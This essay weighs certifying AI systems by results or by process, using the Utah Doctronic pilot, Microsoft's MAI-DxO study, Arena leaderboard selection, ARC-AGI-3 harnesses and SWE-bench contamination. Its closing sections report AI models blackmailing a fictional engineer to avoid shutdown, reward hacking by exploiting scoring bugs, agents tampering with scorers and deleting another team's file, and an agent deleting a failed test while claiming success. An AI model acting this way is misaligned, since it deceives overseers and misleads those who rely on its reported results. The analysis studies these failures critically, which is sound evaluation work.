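When its Utah pilot began, Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time (Deseret News, 2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months of actual use. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. They therefore disagreed with about 6 or 7 renewal recommendations for every 100 requests.

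The two percentages measure different tasks, so the system didn't necessarily get worse. Still, anyone who had read 99 percent as a forecast for renewals would have expected fewer than one objection per 100 requests. The 91 percent comes from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. A doctor's objection also doesn't prove that the system made an error. Of the disagreements Doctronic had analyzed by the time of the state's update, it rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk".

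None of these figures show whether patients are healthier. State officials said they would track whether patients get refills on time and take their medicine, along with safety, satisfaction and cost, according to Medical Economics (2026). But the office postponed most outcome measures until later phases, when it will know more about safety. The decision to reduce supervision will therefore probably rest on the system's agreement with doctors, before anyone knows much about its effect on patients. That order makes sense for limiting harm, but Utah is starting with a weaker kind of evidence than Codman wanted.

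The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The board licenses the doctors whose work the system is taking over, so it had reason to expect a say in it.

Others have objected that the system lacks information. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the complaint that Doctronic can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while a pharmacist can. But the system should be compared with how renewals normally happen, and a doctor who approves one between appointments may not have a recent reading either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also makes a comparison with ordinary practice when it considers whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health records. Requiring that access would regulate the information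 the system has when it decides, regardless of its agreement rate.

### Laws for frontier developers

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, have no defined use for a regulator to certify. State laws therefore mainly regulate the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

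A first violation of the New York law can cost a company up to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. The law therefore puts much less direct pressure on these companies than Medicare's survival standard put on transplant programs. The companies also have less reason to manipulate what they report as a result.

Illinois goes further in checking what developers say about themselves. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the state's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state has required before. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests its framework promised, but if the framework promised too little, the company could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

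Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed something closer to a license. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that transparency laws and similar measures had been useful but were not enough. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, mandatory outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic can afford compliance more easily than a small competitor could, so it is important to examine who would write the tests, but that doesn't make outside testing a bad idea.

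Tests for this kind of permission would differ from a surgeon's score because they would look for a dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon. A high score would count against the model, so the developer would gain if the model did badly. In medicine, a provider who wanted a good score could at least earn it through better care.

### The case for certifying results

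A study that Microsoft published in *Science* on October 22, 2026 is the best recent argument for judging AI by its results. It tested the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which has a language model act as a panel of doctors with different roles. The panel starts with a little information about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and revises its list of possible diseases until it settles on a diagnosis. Older evaluations mostly used multiple-choice questions that laid out all the facts. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," said Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health AI unit, in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

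One group of cases had 304 very hard ones from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the other had more typical ones from emergency departments. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores.

| Share of correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases, physicians using textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
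| Very hard cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

A cost-saving version of the system still got 81 percent of the hard cases right, at less than half the estimated cost of the comparison systems.

Inspecting Microsoft's procedures could not have revealed a gap in accuracy this large. A regulator who checked only training data, documentation and staffing might give the same certificate to MAI-DxO and to a program that was right half as often. Patients would then lose most of the benefit of the better system. Process requirements can also favor large companies with compliance departments, whereas anyone with a working system can take a test.

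Testing an AI system also avoids two of the worst problems with report cards for surgeons. Every system can take the same cases, so evaluators don't need a risk model to compare them. And they don't have to wait years for enough data. With 304 cases and a score of 83 percent, the usual formula for the margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 / 304) ≈ 0.04

or about 4 percentage points either way. A surgeon with 100 operations a year never gets a result that clear. When Microsoft changes the system, evaluators can run all the cases again, which nobody can do with a surgeon's patients.

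### What simulated cases establish about care

Under the study's conditions, MAI-DxO was much better than individual generalist physicians at working out a diagnosis from a case file. That is a considerable achievement and makes benefits in hospitals plausible, but we can't infer from it how large they would be.

In the simulation, another AI model answers the system's questions from the case file. If the system orders a test that the real patient never had, that model makes up a plausible result. Its answers are therefore prompt and in clear medical language, whereas real patients forget when their symptoms began, leave out drugs they are embarrassed about or get too ill to talk. King's complaint about neat summaries also applies to this test, though less strongly.

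The hard cases also come from a journal that picks them because they are difficult and instructive. None of the patients was healthy or had a trivial condition, so these cases can't show how often the system would diagnose a rare disease in someone who doesn't have one. For use in an emergency room, that rate may matter more than the 83 percent.

Suppose 10 out of 10,000 emergency patients have a rare disease, and two systems each recognize it in 83 percent of those 10, or about 8. The first system also wrongly suspects the disease in 5 percent of the other 9,990 patients, so it raises about 500 false alarms, and fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are correct. The second wrongly suspects the disease in only 0.1 percent of them, so it raises about 10 false alarms, and 44 percent of its alarms are correct. Doctors would soon ignore the first system and might be very glad of the second, but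 both would get the same score on a set of cases in which everyone has the disease.

The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary work, and the system's lead was smaller there, though still large, at 33 points compared with 47. But the physicians worked alone in both groups, and Microsoft did not compare the system with teams of specialists, which a hospital would normally call in for a puzzling patient. The study's comparison is more realistic for a rural clinic with a single doctor.

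Diagnosis is also only part of care. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, noted that the model that outperformed doctors in a different study, published in *Science*, had given second opinions, "not real-time decision-making or patient management." Even within diagnosis, one score can hide a weakness. According to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), Arya Rao and colleagues found that language models were very accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the diseases a doctor should consider along the way. Doctors need that list when they have to decide quickly what to rule out.

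Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. This should show how well the system performs with patients, including those who aren't very sick. Like Utah, the study will measure agreement with doctors, which is an awkward standard for a system that may be better than they are. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers would have to give some patients care with the system and others care without it, then follow both groups.

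### The case for certifying process

People who would rather certify how a developer works don't usually claim that results are unimportant. Their best argument is that the worst results are too rare to measure. Suppose an AI system renews n prescriptions without a serious injury. The highest injury rate p that is still reasonably compatible with that record comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

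After 300 renewals without an injury, the true injury rate could be as high as 1 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the state would need about 30,000 renewals in a row without an injury, and it would have to start again whenever the company changed the system enough to matter. No one wants to collect this kind of data on a model that might help someone attack a power grid.

In such cases a regulator has to look at what the developer does to prevent harm. Amodei argues this for frontier models, writing that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it." The regulator would look at, for example, the developer's safeguards against misuse, how it tests them, how well it can see what is going on inside a model, and whether it will hold a model back when something looks wrong. Unlike a test score, which describes one version of a model, good habits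 at the company should also improve the next version.

Access is part of this case because outsiders can't verify a score they can't reproduce. An evaluator inside the lab can see which version the company tested, how many times it ran the test and which results it left out. Incident reporting requirements cover what the tests missed. In organ procurement, for example, a good donation rate would not have revealed the safety problems at Network for Hope. A company that must report a serious failure to the state within 72 hours can't wait until it has a flattering explanation, and other developers may be able to fix the same fault before it hurts anyone.

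A company can follow every procedure required for process certification and still sell a bad product. Saparning makes this objection to ISO standards, which cover whether a company followed the right procedures but not whether a particular system should be running in a particular hospital. Paperwork is also easy to produce, and language models have made it easier.

Saparning's alternative is to score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and the quality of its records, and to approve it only if every score reaches a minimum. For this to work, a high risk score has to mean low risk. Suppose the minimum is 70 and a system scores 40 for human control and 95, 90, 85 and 90 on the others. It fails, even though its average is 80. If approval depended on the average, the developer could make up for an unreliable off switch with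 better accuracy.

Combining evidence about results with evidence about process is sensible. It would prevent the trade Holmström and Milgrom warned about, in which people neglect unmeasured work to do better on what is measured, as long as the neglected work gets its own score. But some scores are hard to set. An evaluator can count wrong diagnoses, while a score of 70 for human control depends on someone's judgment of how many failed shutdowns to allow. Even transplant regulators, who only had to count deaths and failed grafts, had to change their threshold after nine years.

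## Selective cases and selective results in AI evaluation

A minimum score protects patients only if the test used the system they will encounter and cases like theirs. A developer can raise the score without improving the system. It can have the system refuse hard requests or hand them to a person, seek a certificate that covers only easy work, test many versions and publish the best result, or choose favorable test conditions. Refusing hard requests is the closest match to doctors declining to treat heart patients. Other methods have no real equivalent in surgery. For example, a surgeon has only one record and can't pick the best of many, as a developer can when testing several versions of a system.

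### Refused requests

Suppose a medical AI system receives 1,000 patient cases, 700 easy and 300 hard. System A attempts every case, while system B attempts only the easy ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases right | 665 of 700 (95%) | 651 of 700 (93%) |
| Hard cases right | 180 of 300 (60%) | None attempted |
| Right, as a share of cases attempted | 84.5% | 93% |
| Right, as a share of all cases | 84.5% | 65.1% |

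B scores higher on the cases it attempts, although it is worse at easy cases and useless for hard ones. Counting all 1,000 patients reverses the ranking, as counting everyone with a heart attack did for the two invented hospitals. Counting everyone should also be easier here, because software can log each request as it arrives, whereas nobody keeps a list of the people who might have had bypass surgery. The log would still miss patients whom the staff had learned not to send.

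Researchers who study selective prediction, in which a system may decline to answer, keep two figures apart:

coverage = cases attempted / all cases

selective accuracy = cases right / cases attempted

System B answers 70 percent of cases (its coverage) and gets 93 percent of those right (its selective accuracy). A buyer who sees only the selective accuracy can't tell B from a system that answers every case and gets 93 percent right.

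Published results can omit cases in this way without any intent to mislead. The 91 percent agreement rate in Utah covers only the 72 percent of requests for which Doctronic's system recommended renewal. If the doctors would have renewed most of the other 28 percent too, the system is too cautious, but the agreement rate wouldn't show that.

That developers would make their systems refuse hard cases to protect a credential is still a prediction, based on the incentive and on what doctors did under public reporting. Credentials like Utah's are too new to have tested it. Refusals would also be hard to interpret, since a developer may make a system cautious to avoid lawsuits or harm. A sharp rise in refusals just after a credential began to depend on accuracy would be better evidence, especially if similar products without a credential did not show one.

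### When a handover deserves credit

Counting every unanswered case as a failure is too harsh, because a patient whom the system sends to a doctor still gets an answer. If the doctor gets 240 of the 300 hard cases right, B and the doctor together get 891 of 1,000 right, compared with 845 for A alone. They do better than A alone as long as the doctor gets at least 195 right. But A with the same doctor would get 905 right, so B is still the worse system. The fairest way to compare the systems is to score the whole service, including the doctor's time and the patient's wait.

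Handing a case over can also be right when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a handover earns 0 and a wrong answer costs h points. A system with a chance p of being right should answer only if

p − h(1 − p) > 0, which means p > h / (1 + h)

If h is 1, the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If h is 3, it should answer only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

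| Total points | h = 1 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| System A, attempting everything | 690 | 380 |
| System B, attempting easy cases | 602 | 504 |
| System A, attempting easy cases | 630 | 560 |
| System A, handing over 100 hard cases, 80 of which it would get wrong | 750 | 600 |

When errors are this harmful, A does worse than B if it attempts all the hard cases at 60 percent accuracy, so it should not attempt them all. Someone therefore has to decide before the test how bad an error is, because a developer who chose h afterward could pick the value that favored its own system. The last row, in which A recognizes many of its likely mistakes instead of refusing a whole category of patients, gives the best result at either value of h.

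An accuracy score doesn't reward a system for handing over the cases it would get wrong. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) distinguishes refusing to answer because the evidence is insufficient from inventing an answer. It also warns that a model can use the language of uncertainty while being bad at predicting when it is wrong. An evaluator can check this by making the system answer a sample of the cases it handed over. If it gets nearly all of them right, most of the handovers were unnecessary. Medicine has no such test, because nobody can operate on patients just to find out whether their surgeons were right to refuse.

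### Narrow certificates

A developer can keep hard cases out of the score by asking for a narrower certificate. If system A's certificate covered only easy cases, the developer could report 95 percent accuracy without A refusing anyone it was supposed to serve.

Narrow certificates are often sensible. Few people would want an untried system like Doctronic's to begin with new drugs or controlled substances. But comparing a narrowly certified product's score with that of a more widely certified one can mislead buyers. The narrower product may look better because it excludes harder cases, as a hospital does if it performs only planned angioplasties. A certificate for adults with a single chronic illness might cover few of the patients in an ordinary clinic, so it should state roughly what share it covers. Regulators should also fix the scope before the test. If a developer can drop its worst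 categories after seeing the results, its average will rise even when those categories did badly only by chance.

### The best of many private variants

The clearest evidence of selective results in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which on the usual scale gives the chance that model i beats model j as

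1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) / 400))

where R is a model's rating. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million of these comparisons. It found that some companies tested several private variants of a model at once, under anonymous names, and could then choose to publish only one variant's score. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, Google had 10 in early 2025, and academic labs had none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed that the project grew out of their own dealings with Arena.

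Choosing the best of several scores overstates quality, because each score reflects both quality and luck, and the highest tends to have had good luck. A rating's standard error is about 347 / √n points after n votes against evenly matched opponents, ignoring ties, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes. We can use this to calculate how many points a company should expect to gain by testing identical variants and keeping the highest score.

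| Identical variants tested | Expected gain, 1,000 votes each | Expected gain, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh's group tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is only statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that can keep the higher score still benefits from the noise.

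The team also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap is probably a real difference in quality. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good, and I agree in this case, because users benefit when a company releases the better variant.

The dispute is mainly about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a gain in their simulation of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since testing more variants should produce a larger gain. Arena objected that the simulated variants differed in quality by an arbitrary amount. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in. The rough calculation above gives 14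 points for that case, so Arena's figure is reasonable for variants of equal quality. A model with an 11-point lead wins only 51.6 percent of the time, but that lead can still move it up several places where ratings are nearly equal.

Arena also denied favoring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in, but only for companies that had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

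Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), are broader. Any model that Arena tested anonymously before release has a preliminary score until enough people have voted on the released version. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or block publication of the score. But developers may still test several unreleased variants, withdraw them, and see the results privately. Singh's group had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit the number of variants, suggesting three at a time.

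New votes correct well for luck if they replace the old ones. If Arena instead adds 3,000 new votes to the first 3,000, about half of a lucky lead remains. With either method, the public still doesn't learn how many variants a company tried.

With a credential, a small advantage can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a system must get 85 percent of 300 cases right, and the developer's system has a true accuracy of 83 percent. One attempt has about a 20 percent chance of passing. If the developer submits ten equally good variants, each tested on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is

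1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

So a system that isn't good enough will probably get its certificate. If the variant that passed takes a second test on new cases, its chance of passing is again only 20 percent. Hospitals with unusually bad results tend to look better the next year for the same reason.

### One model under two test setups

A developer can also get a better score from the same model by changing the harness, the surrounding software that determines what tools the model can use and what it remembers from one step to the next. The harness can matter a lot on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

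In July 2026 OpenAI complained that the standard harness for the ARC-AGI-3 test made its model GPT-5.6 Sol lose what it had learned. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize, which runs the test, replied that leaving out each company's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

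ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups, and the gap has remained large. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard one, so higher spending on computing doesn't explain the higher score.

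Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the scores of three models from October and November, except for Claude Fable 5.2's higher score, which comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. That list doesn't name the setup, but its other figures match the adapted scores.

| Model | Adapted setup | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.7% | 81.2% |
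| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.5% | 49.8% |

OpenAI's model leads in one column and Anthropic's in the other, so a regulator who wanted to certify only the best model would first have to choose a setup.

The standard setup compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. A credential for a product should depend on the setup its users will get. OpenAI is right that a test without the product's normal memory can understate how well the product works. But a hospital that connects the same model to simpler software can't assume the higher score still applies.

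Switching setups between tests can also make progress look faster than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the test's restricted games in July. Comparing that with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent mixes the effect of the new harness with the model's own improvement. Under the standard setup, scores rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, still a large improvement in about two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used the 99.9 percent score to declare the era of artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

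A harness can also give a model a second try. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe software that has a model write a program of each game's rules and test it against what happens in the game. They reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score. They disclosed this rule, and the software may well be very good, but the procedure can only raise a score. If a system has a 60 percent chance of getting each case right on any try, retrying each failure once, independently, raises its score to 84 percent on average. A hospital couldn't rerun only the wrong diagnoses, because it wouldn't yet know which ones were wrong.

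Companies also choose which tests to advertise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, called the graphs in OpenAI's launch announcement "somewhat selected" to make its models look good. Such selection is normal in advertising, but for a credential, the regulator should name the tests and the setup in advance and require the developer to report every official attempt.

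### Adjusting for difficulty

Evaluators have to adjust for difficulty when systems choose their cases, when two hospitals each test products on their own patients, or when new questions replace ones that have leaked.

The simplest method is to copy the observed-to-expected ratio from surgery. Suppose a group of reference systems gets 94 percent of the easy cases and 50 percent of the hard ones right. At those rates, they would get 808 of system A's 1,000 cases right and 658 of system B's 700. A's ratio is 845 / 808, or 1.05, and B's is 651 / 658, or 0.99. A now correctly ranks ahead, but B still looks close to average because the 300 patients it turned away are in neither its observed nor its expected total.

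Item response theory, which test makers developed for examinations, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test taker together. A common version gives the chance of a right answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. If a is 1, a system with ability 1 has a 73 percent chance of correctly answering a question with difficulty 0 and a 27 percent chance of correctly answering one with difficulty 2. Arena's ratings work in much the same way, with an opponent in place of the question.

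Item response theory can place systems that answered different questions on one scale, as long as enough questions overlap. Getting a given share of hard questions right suggests more ability than getting the same share of easy ones right. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin include the theory among the tools they want to adapt for AI.

The method overestimates a system's ability when the system skips questions it would have missed and the analyst ignores the skipped questions. Suppose a system would get 60 of 100 cases right, all with the same estimated difficulty. If it recognizes and declines 30 of the 40 it would get wrong, its measured accuracy rises to 60 out of 70, or 86 percent. The same problem arose when surgeons refused patients whose frailty they could see but the data did not record.

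### Difficulty for people and for models

If doctors rate the difficulty of each case, their ratings may not match how hard the cases are for a model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on puzzle games that ordinary people can play, although by OpenAI's account it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem that mathematicians had long failed to solve. The low score was partly due to the harness, but even with its memory restored, the model scored 38.3 percent on the public games, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 48 percent for the average human tester.

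The Microsoft study of diagnosis shows a similar mismatch. Physicians did worse on the very hard journal cases than on the typical emergency ones (36 percent correct compared with 47), while MAI-DxO did slightly better (83 percent compared with 80). This doesn't prove that the journal cases were easier for MAI-DxO, because the two sets differ in many ways and a model may have seen some published cases in training. But if a regulator gave extra credit for cases that doctors find hard, a developer could raise its system's adjusted score by choosing journal-style cases, with little risk of lowering the system's accuracy.

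Estimating difficulty from the results of other AI systems avoids that problem but creates two more. First, the estimates go out of date quickly. Two months after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score, GPT-6 Astra, using the adapted setup, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the game levels. Second, AI systems may share weaknesses. If every reference system misses the same dangerous drug interaction, that case will be rated very hard, and the next system that misses it will lose very few points, even if any pharmacist would have caught it. A regulator should set a separate minimum score for such cases, with no adjustment for difficulty.

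## Training for the test and behaving differently under test

A separate minimum score for dangerous cases works only if the developer hasn't trained the system on those cases and the system handles them in the test as it would in actual use. A surgeon is both the person scored and the person who acts, but with AI, the developer trains the system and wants the credential, while the system does the tasks. A developer can inflate a score, for example by training the system on the answers, even if the system does nothing unusual during the test. A system can also cheat during a test against its developer's wishes.

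### Answers in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test's questions or answers. Language models learn from enormous collections of public text and code, so a test built from public material can end up in the training data by accident.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies had used since August 2024 to show how well their models write software. Each problem comes from an issue that programmers had resolved in one of 12 public software projects. The model gets a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Tests that the model can't see then check whether the change works and breaks nothing else. But the programmers' fixes are public, like the rest of the projects' code.

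The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's investigation of the remaining failures. Engineers audited 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Many of the hidden tests rejected correct solutions. One accepted only a function with a particular name, which the problem description never mentioned.

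OpenAI also checked whether models had been trained on the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of the description and the fix, including line numbers, from a problem's identification code alone.

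Because of these two faults, a model can raise its score by remembering answers instead of solving problems. If the 82 flawed problems cannot be solved without prior knowledge of the answers, a model without that knowledge could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6 percent. The best models were already close to that limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included a recollection that a later version of the software had introduced it.

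A contaminated model can therefore beat a better one. Suppose a test has 80 fair problems and 20 flawed ones. The better model solves 72 of the fair problems and none of the flawed ones. The contaminated model solves 68 of the fair problems but has seen the answers to 10 of the flawed ones, so it scores 78 to the better model's 72.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the test no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development. It stopped reporting its scores on the test and urged other developers to stop too. Its evidence supports this conclusion well for scores near the limit. It is weaker evidence of how much contamination had inflated any particular score, because a model that can recite some of the answers may still have worked out most of the problems itself. The company moved to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

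Medicine has no real equivalent of contamination. Upcoding also raises a score without improving the work, but nobody can train a surgeon on the exact patients used for scoring, because each patient arrives after the training and nobody knows the outcome in advance. Written examinations are a closer match. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin point out that people who design tests for humans have long worried about coaching and leaked questions.

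### Training on cases like the test

A developer can also train a model on new cases that resemble the test. This is fine if the training teaches the ability the test is supposed to measure, just as surgeons get better by operating on patients like those they will treat later. But the model may learn only how to handle cases in the test's format.

Anthropic had this problem with its own models. Earlier research had placed models in fictional ethical dilemmas, such as one in which an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better in three such tests. They first generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that rejected the unethical option. Then they changed the responses so that more of them discussed the ethics of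 the situation. Finally, they trained the model on conversations in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma.

| Training | Unethical choices in the tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, ordinary good responses | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, responses with more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to people, with 1/28 as much data as the row above | about 1% |

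The models in the last two rows did equally well on the test but behaved differently elsewhere. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits of other situations, while the model trained on giving advice did better on an older version of those audits. A regulator who saw only the 1 percent could not tell the two models apart. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

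Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. After Anthropic trained it on artificial dilemmas, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differed in many other ways. The experiments are also limited because they used older models and Anthropic's own audits. Kutasov and colleagues still think it makes sense to train directly on a narrow problem, such as a particular trick for getting around a model's rules.

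A hospital can also choose to improve only the outcomes that the report card counts. If it reduces deaths after bypass surgery and changes nothing else, its score is a poor guide to the rest of its care, but some patients are alive who would have died. By contrast, nobody benefits directly when a model stops blackmailing the fictional engineers in a test. A good score on that test is valuable only if it predicts how the model will behave in other situations, so the score loses all its value if training makes that prediction wrong.

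### Inflation without intent

A developer can inflate a score without meaning to deceive. Contamination can happen because a company collected public code and missed some copies of the test in it. Kutasov and colleagues trained on test-like dilemmas because they wanted a safer model, and they published the disappointing result.

Even careful comparison of models can have this effect. In the model of Goodhart's law by Majka and El-Mhamdi, keeping whatever scores highest is enough to select for error, even if nobody aims at it. Suppose a developer tries several mixtures of training data that all produce models with a true accuracy of 70 percent. One mixture happens to contain the answers to 5 percent of the test questions, and the model trained on it gets all of those right. Its score is

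0.95 × 70 + 5 = 71.5 percent

The developer keeps this mixture because it looks best. If it repeats the process with each new model, leaked answers will tend to stay in the training data, even though nobody has looked for them.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, creates a similar problem. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that a model can settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. If a programming task rewards any code that passes the tests, the model gets the same reward whether it fixes the program or finds a way to pass without fixing it. A developer who doesn't notice this may train the model to pass tests without fixing programs.

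Intent matters when a regulator decides on a punishment, but it makes no difference to a hospital that relied on the score, because the product it bought is overrated either way.

### Systems that cheat on tasks

Reward hacking occurs when a system satisfies a check without doing the work the check is meant to verify. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a research organization that tests frontier models, described models that exploited bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. METR did not think the models had misunderstood the tasks, because they disavowed such strategies when asked. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that reward hacking also emerges in frontier models without overfitting, which means fitting a model too closely to particular test cases. A developer therefore can't assume that a test score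 is sound just because the test was kept out of the training data.

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how often AI models cheat when they work as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps on their own. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

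| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8, so the order of the best few models is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance. Two of Google's models also have very different scores, so a certificate for the developer would be a poor guide to how often a particular model cheats.

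An average over scenarios may not show where the cheating happens. A rate of 4 percent could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24. A hospital whose work resembled that scenario would have a serious problem with a model that looked safe. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

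Agents also misreport their work in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2 percent of 8,600 real programming sessions. One agent failed to convert one of a set of tests, deleted it, and announced that it had converted the set. This rate isn't comparable with Gray Swan's figures because it covers only severe cases of one kind of behavior and comes from different tasks.

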